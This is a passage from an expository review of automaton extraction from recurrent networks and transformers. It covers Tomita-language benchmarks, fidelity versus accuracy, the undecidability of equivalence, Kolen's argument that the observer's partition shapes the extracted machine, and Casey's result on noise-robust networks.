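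The example also shows how far accuracy can mislead. Suppose the task had been to recognize the counter's own language, and training had still produced the one-unit network. The network would misclassify one sixth of long random strings. The counter would have perfect accuracy, and a researcher who looked only at the counter's accuracy would conclude that the network had learned to count.

### Results on the Tomita languages

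Most experiments on extraction use the seven languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. The correct automaton for each is known, so researchers can tell whether they have recovered it.

| Language | Strings that belong to it | States | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 4.00 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | 5 | 1.30 |
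| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 1.22 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 | 1.75 |

The state counts are for the minimal automaton. They include the state for strings that no further symbols can bring into the language, which some papers leave out. The last column, from *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), gives the average number of symbols one must change in a string of length 14 to move it into or out of the language. In languages 5 and 6 a single change is always enough, so a network must take every symbol into account to classify strings reliably.

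Wang and colleagues (2017) trained ten networks on each language, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. These were second-order networks, which multiply the previous state by the input. All of them reached 100% accuracy on the test set. They then used k-means to extract a machine from each network once for each number of clusters K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. An extraction was successful if the machine classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for language 1, 50% for language 3 and 75% on average.

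The networks made no mistakes on the test set, so every failure of accuracy was also a failure of fidelity. But the success rate for the same networks depends on which values of K are tested. The automaton for language 3 has five states, so three or four clusters could not produce it, and 20 of the 130 attempts were bound to fail. For every language except 1 and 2, results were poor and erratic when K was below 8 and much better above that.

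A machine with a perfect score was not always the intended one. For languages 3, 4 and 7, the extracted machines that Wang and colleagues show have 6, 5 and 7 states, while the intended machines have 5, 4 and 5. They attribute the extra states to the minimum string length of 3 in the data. The test set had the same minimum, so the machines were not tested on shorter strings.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks with only nine units on languages 3 and 4. The networks were perfect on the test set, and the machines extracted from them scored 93% and 98%. As the strings grew to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the machines made fewer, until the "incorrect" machines were more accurate than their networks. The researchers suggest using such machines to handle long sequences, but this seems to overrate them. The test kept the natural proportion of strings inside and outside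 each language, and at length 200 only about one string in 17 million contains no 000 and so belongs to language 4. A machine that rejected everything would get practically all of a sample of 100,000 right for that language. The researchers point out that rejected strings increasingly dominate the test as length grows.

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the procedure on five types of network with about the same number of parameters. For languages 5 and 6, they recovered the correct machine from second-order networks and a similar type with "multiplicative integration" (MI), but never from simple recurrent networks or the two more elaborate types in common use, LSTMs and GRUs.

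*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* reports using k-means to extract correct machines for languages 1 to 6 from simple recurrent networks. The earlier failures therefore do not show that such networks cannot form the right states for these languages. The networks in that paper had 100 units and had trained on much longer strings, and the extraction used 20 clusters. The earlier failures reflect a combination of network, training and cluster count, and nobody has shown which was decisive.

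For language 7, the same k-means procedure returned a machine with a single state, which agreed with the network on 57% of strings. A one-state machine gives the same answer to every string, so it reached 57% without using the input. State merging averaged 99.6% agreement and found the exact automaton in three of five runs.

### Fidelity measured separately

Wang and colleagues also measured fidelity on imperfect networks, a test Jacobsson had found missing. They flipped the labels of four training strings, trained one network of each type on languages 3, 4 and 7, and extracted machines with K = 20. The networks still scored 99% or more. Fidelity was at least 89% for four of the five types, but for the MI networks it was 98%, 69% and 40% on the three languages.

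The researchers attribute the low values to MI networks being more sensitive to noise in the training data. Their results suggest that the extraction is a more likely cause. If a network is right on 99% of strings and a machine agrees with it on 40%, the machine can be right on at most about 41%, so it has missed something the network does well. Fidelity also rose when they increased K from 6 to 30 without changing the network. These results come from a single trial, so the exact values may not replicate.

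Adriaensen and Maene give the clearest figures for transformers. They trained three small transformers on each of seven languages, using strings of length 32, to predict the target machine's state after every symbol. They tested on strings of length 100 and scored the last ten positions. They also recorded the average correct length, or how far a transformer gets on average before its first mistake (the maximum is 101). They compared each extracted machine with the transformer's own predictions, so the machine's score is its fidelity.

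| Language | Transformer accuracy | Average correct length | Machine fidelity | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (starts with 1) | 65.0% | 59.3 | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Ones (only 1s) | 100% | 101.0 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Grid 2 | 100% | 101.0 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Grid 3 | 95.0% | 77.1 | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Dyck 1 (brackets, depth 1) | 99.6% | 88.1 | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Dyck 2 (brackets, depth 2) | 100% | 45.0 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
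| Parity (odd number of 1s) | 45.8% | 17.1 | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The Grid machines move left or right along a row of squares and stay put at the ends, much like the three-state counter. One extraction for First and one for Parity reached the 30-second limit, and each returned a large, unfinished machine.

The accuracy and fidelity columns are nearly identical because, when the extracted machine is the target, it agrees with the transformer exactly where the transformer is right. Recovering the target therefore doesn't show that the machine is faithful to the transformer. Most of the Parity extractions recovered the target, but their fidelity was 49.6%, which is about what guessing would give for a language with only two states. Adriaensen and Maene claim faithfulness only for transformers that have learned their language, which fits these numbers.

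Training only on strings in the language had the opposite result. On Ones, the transformers' accuracy fell to 0%, while the extracted machines agreed with them at 100% of the scored positions. On First, accuracy was 41.7% and fidelity was again 100%. None of these extractions recovered the target, because both the machines and the transformers lacked the rejecting state. Even so, these machines describe their networks much better than the correct machines extracted for Parity describe theirs.

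### Can anyone prove that a machine and a network agree?

All these scores come from finite samples, so they cannot show that a network and an automaton agree on every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no general procedure can decide this for one broad class of networks. These networks are language models, which give each string a numerical weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. They use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and their numbers can have unlimited precision.

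The proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. A recurrent network of this kind can simulate any program, one step for each symbol it reads, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output. While it is 0, the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as a certain one-state automaton does. If the program stops, the network's weights for strings change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, so a general test of equivalence would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence.

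Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. If the weights the network assigns to strings form a probability distribution, an approximate question is easier: whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the network and the automaton. One can list strings until both have assigned them a total probability of at least 1 − c. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either, so the search can stop. With a limit on length, this approximate question is NP-hard, and that result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision.

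These are worst-case results, and individual networks can be easy to check. For the one-unit network, simple arithmetic shows that the two-state machine has a fidelity of 100% on every distribution. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether exact equivalence is also undecidable for networks with smoother activation functions, which many networks in this literature use.

Fidelity for an arbitrary trained network is still an estimate from a sample, but two papers from late 2026 obtain proofs by restricting the networks or adding assumptions. The procedure in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* encloses the network's possible states in numerical intervals and ends with a proof of equivalence, a confirmed counterexample or no verdict. *Differentiable Exact Learning* proves that its networks match the extracted machines on all valid inputs if certain assumptions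 about the networks hold. It adds that its finite-precision measurements do not establish this for runs of unlimited length.

### Same behavior, different states

Even a proof of perfect agreement would cover only outputs. The one-unit network accepts the strings that end in 1, and so does a second network with the update rule s′ = x, whose activation is the last symbol. The two-state machine therefore has perfect fidelity to both. But the first network keeps much more than the last symbol. Its activation, written in binary, lists the symbols in reverse order, so it loses only the zeros at the start of the string. After 110, for example, s is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. A researcher who used the two-state machine to work out what the first network remembers would get the wrong answer, despite the machine's perfect fidelity.

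Trained networks differ in this way too. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for Tomita 6 after 2 and after 20 passes through its training data. It scored 100% both times, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer sample strings after 20 passes. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall with further training. Merrill and Tsilivis infer that training continued to merge redundant states after the outputs were already right. Minimization removes such differences, so they would not appear in the final machine or its fidelity. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats each distinct activation vector as its own state instead of grouping them, so the redundant states remain visible.

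One reply is that for many purposes only behavior matters. If the machine will replace the network, nobody needs to know what the network's states were. Zhou calls this extraction "using" networks, and even fidelity is unnecessary as long as the machine is accurate.

Verification is a harder case. Wang and colleagues propose using an automaton to look for strings where a one-symbol change alters the network's answer but not the automaton's. They tested this with the correct automata for Tomita 3, 4 and 7 on strings of length 200. A simple recurrent network that had learned the short strings of Tomita 3 kept its answer under these changes for only about 4% of the accepted strings. They suggest using an extracted automaton when the correct one is unknown.

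Such a test does not depend on the internal states, so the reply holds for it too, but only as far as the machine and the network agree. If the machine helps to find a suspected error, running the network once shows whether the error is real. If the search finds nothing, or someone proves that the machine never accepts a forbidden string, the result applies to the network only if the two agree on every string that the search or proof covers. A fidelity of 99.9% on random strings does not guarantee this, because the forbidden strings may be among the remaining 0.1%.

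## The argument that the observer's partition decides the machine

Fidelity scores compare one particular machine with a network, so they do not show whether any finite machine could match the network, or whether another observer would have found a different kind of machine. Kolen raised both doubts in *Fool's Gold* in 1993, soon after the first extraction papers appeared. One argument concerns networks that pull neighboring microstates apart, and the other concerns observers who divide the same system in different ways.

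### Neighboring microstates that separate

Kolen defines a state by future-equivalence, so a cell of a partition can be a state only if all its microstates produce the same outputs from then on. Extraction methods of the time grouped microstates by proximity, which works if nearby microstates produce the same future outputs. But some systems are sensitive to initial conditions, which is one of the characteristics of chaos. The distance between neighbors grows exponentially while the system stays within a bounded region, so every cell, however small, contains microstates that eventually diverge. The extracted state then leads to several next states whatever the input, and the machine looks nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

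Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three state units. The network outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Its update equation has no input term, so the current microstate determines all its later behavior. Kolen started the network from 1,000 microstates inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh iteration the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, so nearly identical starting points were giving different outputs. After 17 iterations the points were spreading along a sheet, and by iteration 50 they covered the whole attractor, the region where the network's activity stays.

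In one of Kolen's smaller examples, a number x between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part. The observer writes A if x is below 1/3, C if it is above 2/3, and B otherwise. From 0.2, x goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2, so the record is ABCB repeating. From 0.201, the record is the same until the seventh step, when x is 0.728 instead of 0.6 and the observer writes C instead of B. If the starting points differ by 0.000001, the records agree until step 18. Making the gap a thousand times smaller therefore delays the first difference by eleven steps, but any gap above zero eventually produces one.

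The one-unit network from the earlier sections does the opposite, since each symbol halves the distance between two microstates. It still yielded a false three-state counter, but only because the cell boundaries were in the wrong places. Kolen's argument is about networks for which no placement of the boundaries would help.

### How far the first argument reaches

The separation of microstates matters only if it affects the output. Suppose a network has one unit that doubles as above and another that flips between 0 and 1 at every step, and the output depends only on the second. Its microstates separate forever, yet a two-state machine predicts the output perfectly. By Kolen's own definition, microstates that differ only in the first unit are the same state. So sensitivity alone does not rule out a finite machine. The argument does hold for the three-unit network, because the output boundary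 there runs through the spreading points.

Jacobsson tested how extraction handles chaos by applying CrySSMEx to the logistic map, which replaces a number s between 0 and 1 with a·s·(1 − s) at each step. The constant a determines whether s settles down, cycles or behaves chaotically. The observations were 100,000 steps of the map, and the output symbols recorded whether s had risen, fallen or stayed the same. For six values of a between 3.7 and 4.0, the algorithm kept splitting macrostates without reaching a deterministic machine, and the number of states grew exponentially. At a = 4.0 the computer ran out of memory after 15 rounds. The larger machines generally predicted more symbols before their first mistake, but the number of states per correctly predicted symbol also rose exponentially. Kolen's argument implies this pattern. At a = 3.85, however, three states were enough to predict the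 output indefinitely, although extraction at 3.80 and 3.90 never finished.

Kolen specified the three-unit network by an equation and did not report training it, so it shows that a recurrent network can have such dynamics but not that trained networks commonly do. Wiles, Blair and Bodén provide better evidence on that point in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. They accept Kolen's point about sensitivity and describe trained networks that depend on a form of it. These networks read strings of n a's followed by n b's and predict the next symbol. In one with two hidden units, each a shrinks the microstate's distance from one fixed point to roughly 78% of what it was. The first b moves the microstate near a second fixed point, and each further b multiplies its distance from that point by about 1.36. The two rates nearly cancel, so the microstate crosses the output boundary after about as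 many b's as there were a's.

The network thus stores the count as a distance. The microstates after 20 a's and after 21 a's are extremely close, but they are not future-equivalent, because the first must be followed by 20 b's and the second by 21. Any partition with finitely many cells must eventually put two such microstates in the same cell. The premise that neighbors can have different futures is therefore true of at least some trained networks, and this one does its task by keeping such neighbors separate.

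An obvious reply is that nobody ever runs a network on infinitely many strings. Jacobsson notes that real domains are finite, so a finite machine is always possible in principle. If a network starts from a fixed microstate and reads strings of at most T binary symbols, it can reach at most 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 1 microstates, and a partition could give each one its own cell. Wiles and colleagues concede this, and give 100 states as the size of the finite machine for a network that handled the language up to n = 49.

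They doubt that the 100 states explain anything. Networks trained on n from 1 to 11 often went on to predict strings of length n = 12 and 13, and one reached 18. A machine with separate states for each training length would have had none for the longer strings, whereas the description in terms of matched contraction and expansion predicts that the network will continue. They compare the network to a computer with four gigabytes of memory, which is strictly a finite machine but nobody describes it that way. The comparison seems fair, though they point out that a computer works perfectly until it runs out of memory, while noise in a network's activations makes mistakes steadily more likely as the strings get longer.

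So the reply about finite domains shows that a finite machine exists, but not that it is useful. It also changes the meaning of a state count, which for a network of this type reflects the length of the longest string the researcher chose to consider.

### Complexion and complexity class

Kolen made his other argument with Jordan Pollack in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993). They were responding to a habit in cognitive science of inferring the complexity of a mental process from the complexity of a description of behavior. Chomsky, for example, had argued that finite-state models are inadequate for human language, and many researchers concluded that the mind must run something more powerful.

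Kolen and Pollack distinguish two meanings of "complexity". Complexion is the number of moving parts in a system, which for an automaton is its number of states. Complexity class is the kind of machine that a description requires, however many parts the machine has. Context-sensitive languages rank above the regular and context-free languages, and they require a machine whose working memory can grow in proportion to the input. The usual example is the language of strings with n a's, then n b's, then n c's. A stack can match the b's against the a's, but doing so empties the stack and leaves no count to compare with the c's.

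An observer can easily change a system's complexion. A rock has one state at the scale of everyday life and a vast number at the scale of atoms. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already used this abundance of states to argue against computational accounts of the mind. The logistic map at a = 3.5, for example, cycles through four values, approximately 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501. Jacobsson's output symbols alternate between "fell" and "rose", so two states are enough to describe the cycle. An observer who recorded only whether the value was above 0.85 would write one "high" followed by three "lows", and would need four states to track the cycle. Both machines are minimal and deterministic, and both correctly describe the symbols their observers recorded.

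Kolen and Pollack say that neither Putnam nor Searle had asked whether the observer can also change the complexity class. They use a dot on a spinning bicycle wheel as their example.

### The rotating point

A dot moves around a circle at a steady speed, and two observers record its position at regular intervals. One divides the circle into halves and writes r or l. The other divides it into three equal parts and writes r, c or l. Each sentence begins with a run of r's and ends just before the next run of r's.

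Suppose the dot moves 54 degrees between observations and starts at 10 degrees. The first observer's halves meet at 0 and 180 degrees, and the second observer's regions meet at 0, 120 and 240.

| Turn | Positions in degrees | Two regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 64, 118, 172, 226, 280, 334 | rrrrlll | rrrccll |
| 2 | 28, 82, 136, 190, 244, 298, 352 | rrrllll | rrcclll |
| 3 | 46, 100, 154, 208, 262, 316 | rrrlll | rrccll |

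The next position is 10 degrees again, and the pattern repeats. A half-turn takes three and a third observations, so every run in the first record has three or four symbols. Kolen and Pollack find that any fixed speed gives at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three regions. They also find that the runs within a sentence never differ in length by more than one symbol.

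A finite automaton is enough here. Each observer has three sentences, and any finite set of strings is regular. The dot visits only 20 positions, so a cycle of 20 states reproduces either record exactly, and no way of dividing the circle could require more than 20 states.

Kolen and Pollack get the higher language classes by pooling the sentences of many dots with different speeds. A dot that moves 5.4 degrees per observation gives runs of 33 or 34, and slower dots give longer ones. Across all speeds, the two-region observer collects every sentence in which a run of r's is followed by an equal or nearly equal run of l's. That language is context-free but not regular, for the same reason as the language of a's followed by equally many b's. The three-region observer collects sentences in which all three runs are nearly equal, and that language is context-sensitive but not context-free. Kolen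 and Pollack justify this last claim by saying that the language is a finite union of context-sensitive languages. That is not enough, because a union can be simpler than the sets that make it up. Their conclusion is still correct, because the standard proof for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's also works here.

Kolen and Pollack got the same result without pooling by building a single deterministic system of five equations. Two variables hold the position of a rotating point, and the others generate chaotic noise and smooth it into a slowly drifting speed. Over time this one point produces runs of many different lengths, and plots of the run lengths show a diagonal line for both observers. A regular language with arbitrarily long matched runs would also produce horizontal or vertical lines, because some part of a long sentence could be repeated any number of times without leaving the language.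 They conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property like mass but "emerges from the interaction of system state dynamics and measurement".

### Testing the premises of the rotating point

The result depends more on the pooling than on the change from two regions to three. A single dot moving at a steady speed produces a regular language under both observers. The drifting system produces a non-regular language only if its speed comes arbitrarily close to zero, because a minimum speed limits the length of runs and so makes the set of possible sentences finite. A plot cannot settle whether the language is regular, since a large enough finite automaton reproduces any finite collection of runs. The change of class therefore applies to an idealized family of speeds with no lower limit above zero. For a real wheel, the observers would disagree about which description is more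 convenient.

Jacobsson reports a different objection from Peter Tiňo, that Kolen divides up time as well as space. This somewhat weakens the bicycle wheel example, where the matched runs come from sampling the dot at regular intervals. If an observer wrote a symbol only when the dot entered a new region, the record would be rlrlrl at every speed, and two states would describe all the dots. A recurrent network already runs in discrete steps, so a researcher who studies one doesn't have to choose a sampling rate. But Jacobsson answers that different ways of dividing a continuous space can still give different results, however time is treated. The drifting system supports this answer, because its equations update the point step by step, as a recurrent network does.

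Others might say that the observers have found a memory that was already there, with the speed and angle of the dot acting as a stack. Kolen and Pollack reply that a stack can push and pop symbols in any order, which the dot cannot do. That is true, but matched runs require only a counter, and the speed of the dot fixes the length of both runs. The runs are nearly equal partly because the dot sweeps equal angles in equal times, which is a property of the system. An observer who divided the circle into one third and two thirds would find runs in a ratio of about one to two, so the partition determines how this regularity appears in the record but doesn't create it.

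The observer's choice of where sentences begin and end also matters. Kolen and Pollack point out that, with two regions, an observer who counts a run of r's, a run of l's and another run of r's as one sentence gets a context-sensitive language from the same record that gave a context-free one. This is perhaps their most telling example, because the regions and the sampling rate stay the same and only the sentence boundaries change.

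### What the system contributes

Other researchers have since studied the division of labor between system and observer in more controlled settings. Cavaliere and Leupold (2009), in *Complexity through the Observation of Simple Systems*, surveyed a line of work in which a simple grammar rewrites a string step by step, and a finite automaton reads the whole string after each step and writes down one symbol. One of their grammars can turn S into A, add B's after the A, turn each of these letters into C, and turn each C into t. One run goes

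S, A, AB, ABB, CBB, CCB, CCC, tCC, ttC, ttt.

An observer that writes "a" at every step, whatever the string, records only the length of each run, and the resulting language is regular. A second observer of the same grammar writes nothing for S, "a" while the string begins with A, "b" while it begins with C and "c" once it begins with t. It discards runs that don't follow this sequence. For the run above it writes aaabbbccc, and over all runs it produces the context-sensitive language of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's.

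Cavaliere and Leupold show that, with suitable finite-state observers, one fixed context-free grammar can yield every language that a computer program could list. But if a grammar limits how many rewritable letters a string can contain at once, every observer of this type gets a regular language from it. These results support Kolen and Pollack's claim that the observer affects the complexity class, but they also show that the system's workspace limits the complexity an observer can get from it.

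A more powerful machine cannot make up for a poor partition. Kolen considered describing a chaotic network with a pushdown automaton, or something stronger, instead of a finite automaton, but rejected the idea because the partition itself can introduce complexity into the record. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) adds that with a sufficiently weak observer, even a Turing machine cannot recognize some languages that a finite automaton can recognize with a better observer. For example, if an observer reports only the length of a string, no machine that depends on the report can distinguish 01 from 10, so none can recognize the strings that end in 1. The same problem arises when two microstates share a cell but have different futures.

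Dependence on an observer does not make the answer arbitrary. Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, treat the logistic map as a computer and specify the measurement. They start the map at 0.5 and record whether each later value is below 0.5. A rule translates each yes-or-no question into a short word of 0s and 1s, and the answer is yes if that word ever appears in the record. To keep the observer from doing the computing, the rule must be easy to compute and the same for every value of the map's parameter a.

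Under these conditions, for almost every value of a, an ordinary program that can look up the digits of a can answer all the questions efficiently. For some exceptional values, the map is as powerful as a Turing machine. Rojas and Yampolsky also prove that all these exceptional maps are chaotic. Because the measurement is the same throughout, these differences in power come from the maps. Kolen and Pollack are right that complexity class, unlike mass, depends on how the system is measured. But once someone chooses a measurement, the class is definite, much as relative velocity is definite once someone chooses a frame of reference.

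### The choices left open in a trained network

When a network recognizes a formal language, the task fixes most of what the observers of the bicycle wheel had to choose. The network takes one step per symbol, each string has a beginning and an end, and a fixed output threshold determines whether the network accepts the string. The accepted strings therefore form one definite language, however a researcher partitions the hidden state. The three-state counter was an incorrect description of the one-unit network's language, not another valid one.

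Jacobsson makes a similar point when defending the claim that CrySSMEx needs no user settings. A network's output symbols normally follow from its task, whereas several choices are conceivable for the bare logistic map. Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995) uses the network's own division of microstates into accepting and rejecting as the first step of its partition.

Kolen's claim that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton is too strong for trained recognizers, because the network and its output rule determine whether the accepted language is regular. But the number of internal states does depend on the researcher's choices. The Tomita 3 network had eight or five, depending on what counted as the same state. Both the count and the language class depend on the system and how it is measured, but the training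 task provides a default measurement only for the outputs, not for the hidden state. A researcher who studies hidden activations without tying them to any output therefore has no default measurement, like the two observers at the wheel.

Kolen also accepted that none of this matters for some purposes. If an engineer trains a network only to find a finite state machine and then discards the network, its dynamics may be irrelevant to the resulting machine. This is the same as Zhou's distinction, described earlier, between using a network and understanding it.

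Some groups had responded to the problem by changing the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous update with a step function, so activations could take only a few values. Kolen objected that such a network has clusters in the same trivial sense as a digital circuit, and that there were already good algorithms for learning finite automata directly. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise during training, which is a milder change because the network remains continuous and forms its clusters as it trains.

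Jacobsson concludes that the critique is justified but is not a reason to give up extraction. Other methods of analysis can also give ambiguous answers, recurrent networks are hard to study without some such tool, and a tool becomes more trustworthy once its users know how it fails. Since extraction produces only finite machines, Jacobsson also proposes that researchers ask how well a finite machine approximates the network, rather than whether the method has identified the right language class. This is sensible for machines meant as approximations, but it gives up the claim that the network "is" the machine. That claim needs evidence from the network's dynamics, which is sometimes available. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that if a network robustly implements a finite automaton, the grid method will recover it once the grid is fine enough.

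## When the network's dynamics support a partition

Casey's result suggests that some partitions reflect the network more than the observer, since there would otherwise be no reason to expect finer grids to settle on one machine. Two conditions describe such partitions. In these conditions, f(h, x) is the microstate that follows h when the network reads x, g(h) is the network's answer in microstate h (accept or reject), and π(h) is the macrostate that contains h.

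- Closure: if π(h) = π(h′), then π(f(h, x)) = π(f(h′, x)) for every input x.
- Output purity: if π(h) = π(h′), then g(h) = g(h′).

A partition is closed if the current macrostate and the input alone determine the next macrostate. It is output-pure if all the microstates in a macrostate produce the same output.

If both conditions hold, any two microstates in the same macrostate are future-equivalent. Purity means they give the same output now. Closure means they again share a macrostate after reading the same next symbol, so their outputs match again, and likewise after every further symbol. A machine with one state per macrostate therefore agrees with the network on every string.

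*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* uses equivalent conditions to define when a recurrent network behaves as a finite state machine. It lets parts of the activation space belong to no state, which is useful because a network may never enter most of that space.

The one-unit network, with its update rule s′ = 0.5s + 0.5x, shows that a partition can meet one condition and fail the other. With q = 3, each symbol moves a whole cell into a single next cell:

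| Cell | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low (0 to 1/3) | 0 to 1/6, in low | 1/2 to 2/3, in middle |
| middle (1/3 to 2/3) | 1/6 to 1/3, in low | 2/3 to 5/6, in high |
| high (2/3 to 1) | 1/3 to 1/2, in middle | 5/6 to 1, in high |

This partition is closed, but it isn't output-pure, because the middle cell contains both 0.375, which the network rejects, and 0.5, which it accepts. The three-state counter's transitions are correct on every string, and it tracks which third of the range the activation is in. Only its "accept" and "reject" labels are wrong. Adding the network's threshold, 0.5, as another boundary gives four cells that meet both conditions, and minimization reduces them to the correct two states.

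Boundaries at 0.5 and 0.6 cause the opposite problem. All microstates in a cell give the same output, but an input of 1 moves some microstates in the lowest cell to the middle cell and others to the top one. The extracted machine would look nondeterministic, but this is harmless because the two upper cells give the same outputs for any future inputs.

In every network, the partition that groups microstates exactly when they are future-equivalent meets both conditions. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the microstates that a recognizer can reach fall into finitely many such groups exactly when its language is regular. More than one partition can meet both conditions, as those at q = 2 and q = 4 do in the one-unit network.

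### Two machines from the doubling map

The observer has more freedom to choose a partition when a system has no output of its own, as with Kolen's doubling map, which takes x to 2x and drops the whole-number part. Doubling stretches every interval, so the current cell cannot determine the next one. At best, it determines the probability of each possible next cell, regardless of the earlier cells. This is a probabilistic form of closure.

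Suppose the starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an observer cuts the range at 1/2 and writes L for the left half or R for the right. Half of the points in each half go to L and the rest go to R, so the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Earlier letters don't change the odds of the next one, so a machine with one state describes the record.

Another observer cuts the interval at 1/3 and 2/3 and records each point as A, B or C. Doubling maps A onto A and B, B onto C and A, and C onto B and C. Each cell has two equally likely successors, and no two cells have the same pair, so this observer's machine needs three states.

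Statistical complexity measures how much information a machine's current state holds about the past. It is zero for the one-state machine and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the machine with three equally likely states.

Both observers are correct. In both partitions, doubling takes cell boundaries to cell boundaries, so each cell stretches over whole cells. Adler's *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* develops a general theory of such partitions. A single cut at 0.4 lacks this property because the left cell stretches to 0.8 and covers only part of the right one. The odds of the next symbol then depend on symbols before the current one.

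The two observers agree on how unpredictable the system is, since each record gains one bit of new information per step, and differ only on how much memory it has. Closure in this probabilistic sense therefore does not determine a unique machine, or even a unique amount of memory.

### What a misplaced cut does

Both cuts of the doubling map are generating partitions, so the complete record of symbols identifies the starting point. Each symbol halves the range of possible starting points. Generating partitions also give new information at the highest rate possible for any partition. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) gives another example, the logistic map with its parameter set to 4 and a cut at 1/2.

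Finding a generating partition is usually hard. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) calls such a partition the theoretical ideal of the field but says that constructing one still "faces fundamental difficulties". Experimenters often choose a threshold instead and record whether each measurement is above or below it.

Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied the effect of misplacing the threshold. Their main example was the tent map, which doubles x if it is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2x. Two points equally far from 1/2 on opposite sides have the same next value. A threshold at 1/2 gives them different symbols, but if it moves to either side, points close enough to 1/2 share a symbol with their mirror images, and no later symbol can separate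 them.

The cut at 1/2 allows every sequence of the two symbols, but a misplaced cut makes some sequences impossible. Bollt and colleagues follow the sequence abbba, where a means below the cut and b means above it. With the cut at 0.375, a point starting at 0.36 produces this sequence by moving through 0.72, 0.56, 0.88 and 0.24. With the cut at 0.3125, no starting point produces it. With the cut at 0.25, the sequence is possible again, for example when a point starts at 0.13 and moves through 0.26, 0.52, 0.96 and 0.08.

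Bollt and colleagues measured the overall effect by computing the topological entropy, the rate at which the number of different words grows with their length. If Nₙ is the number of words with n symbols, the entropy is the limit of (ln Nₙ)/n. It is ln 2 for the correct cut, because all 2ⁿ words occur. They tried 1,024 positions of the cut, and the entropy was typically lower when the cut was misplaced. But it did not fall steadily as the cut moved away from 1/2, because words that had disappeared could reappear. They found similar behavior in a two-dimensional map and in measurements of a chemical reaction. The longer paper, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition* (2001), calls the loss of entropy "sometimes extremely" large and adds that many different trajectories can produce the same record.

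Someone who cut the tent map at 0.3125 might conclude that the system cannot produce the sequence abbba. The sequence never appears in the record, but its absence results from the position of the cut. A researcher who chooses a threshold above which a hidden unit counts as "on" could make the same mistake.

### What noise guarantees

A theorem in Casey's (1996) *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* gives a reason to expect good partitions in some networks. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states it, a network that robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton must divide its activation space into disjoint closed regions, one for each state of the automaton. Each region has a nonempty interior, so some of its microstates can change slightly in any direction without leaving the region.

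A simplified argument shows why a network that is robust to noise can have only finitely many automaton states. Suppose noise can move the activations by up to ε in any direction at every step, and the network must still give the right answers. Every microstate within ε of one the network visits must then lead to the same later outputs as that one, so each state of the automaton occupies a region of some width. The regions of two different states can't overlap, because a microstate in both would have to lead to two different sets of later outputs. Activations are bounded, so only finitely many regions fit. If a single unit ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, there is room for about ten.

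The one-unit network is not robust in this sense, although its language is regular. After the string 1, its activation is exactly 0.5, and any downward disturbance makes it reject the string. The strings 110, 1110, 11110 and so on lead to rejected microstates arbitrarily close to 0.5. For every odd q, the cell that contains 0.5 therefore also contains microstates that the network rejects, so a finer grid doesn't guarantee the right machine.

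Changing the update rule to s′ = 0.4s + 0.6x makes the network robust to noise. A final 0 now leaves s below 0.4 and a final 1 leaves it at 0.6 or above, so the answers stay correct even if noise of up to 0.05 disturbs every step. The grid method still produces the false counter at q = 3, but from q = 5 on, no cell is wide enough to contain both accepted and rejected microstates. The extracted machine then always reduces to the correct two states, which is the kind of recovery Casey's result predicts.

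The theorem assumes a network that already performs a finite-state task robustly. It does not show that training produces such networks, or how fine the grid must be for an unfamiliar network. It supports the minimal machine as a division by future behavior, but the region for one state may consist of several separate pieces, so there can be more clusters than states. In the Tomita 3 network, eight clusters made up five states.

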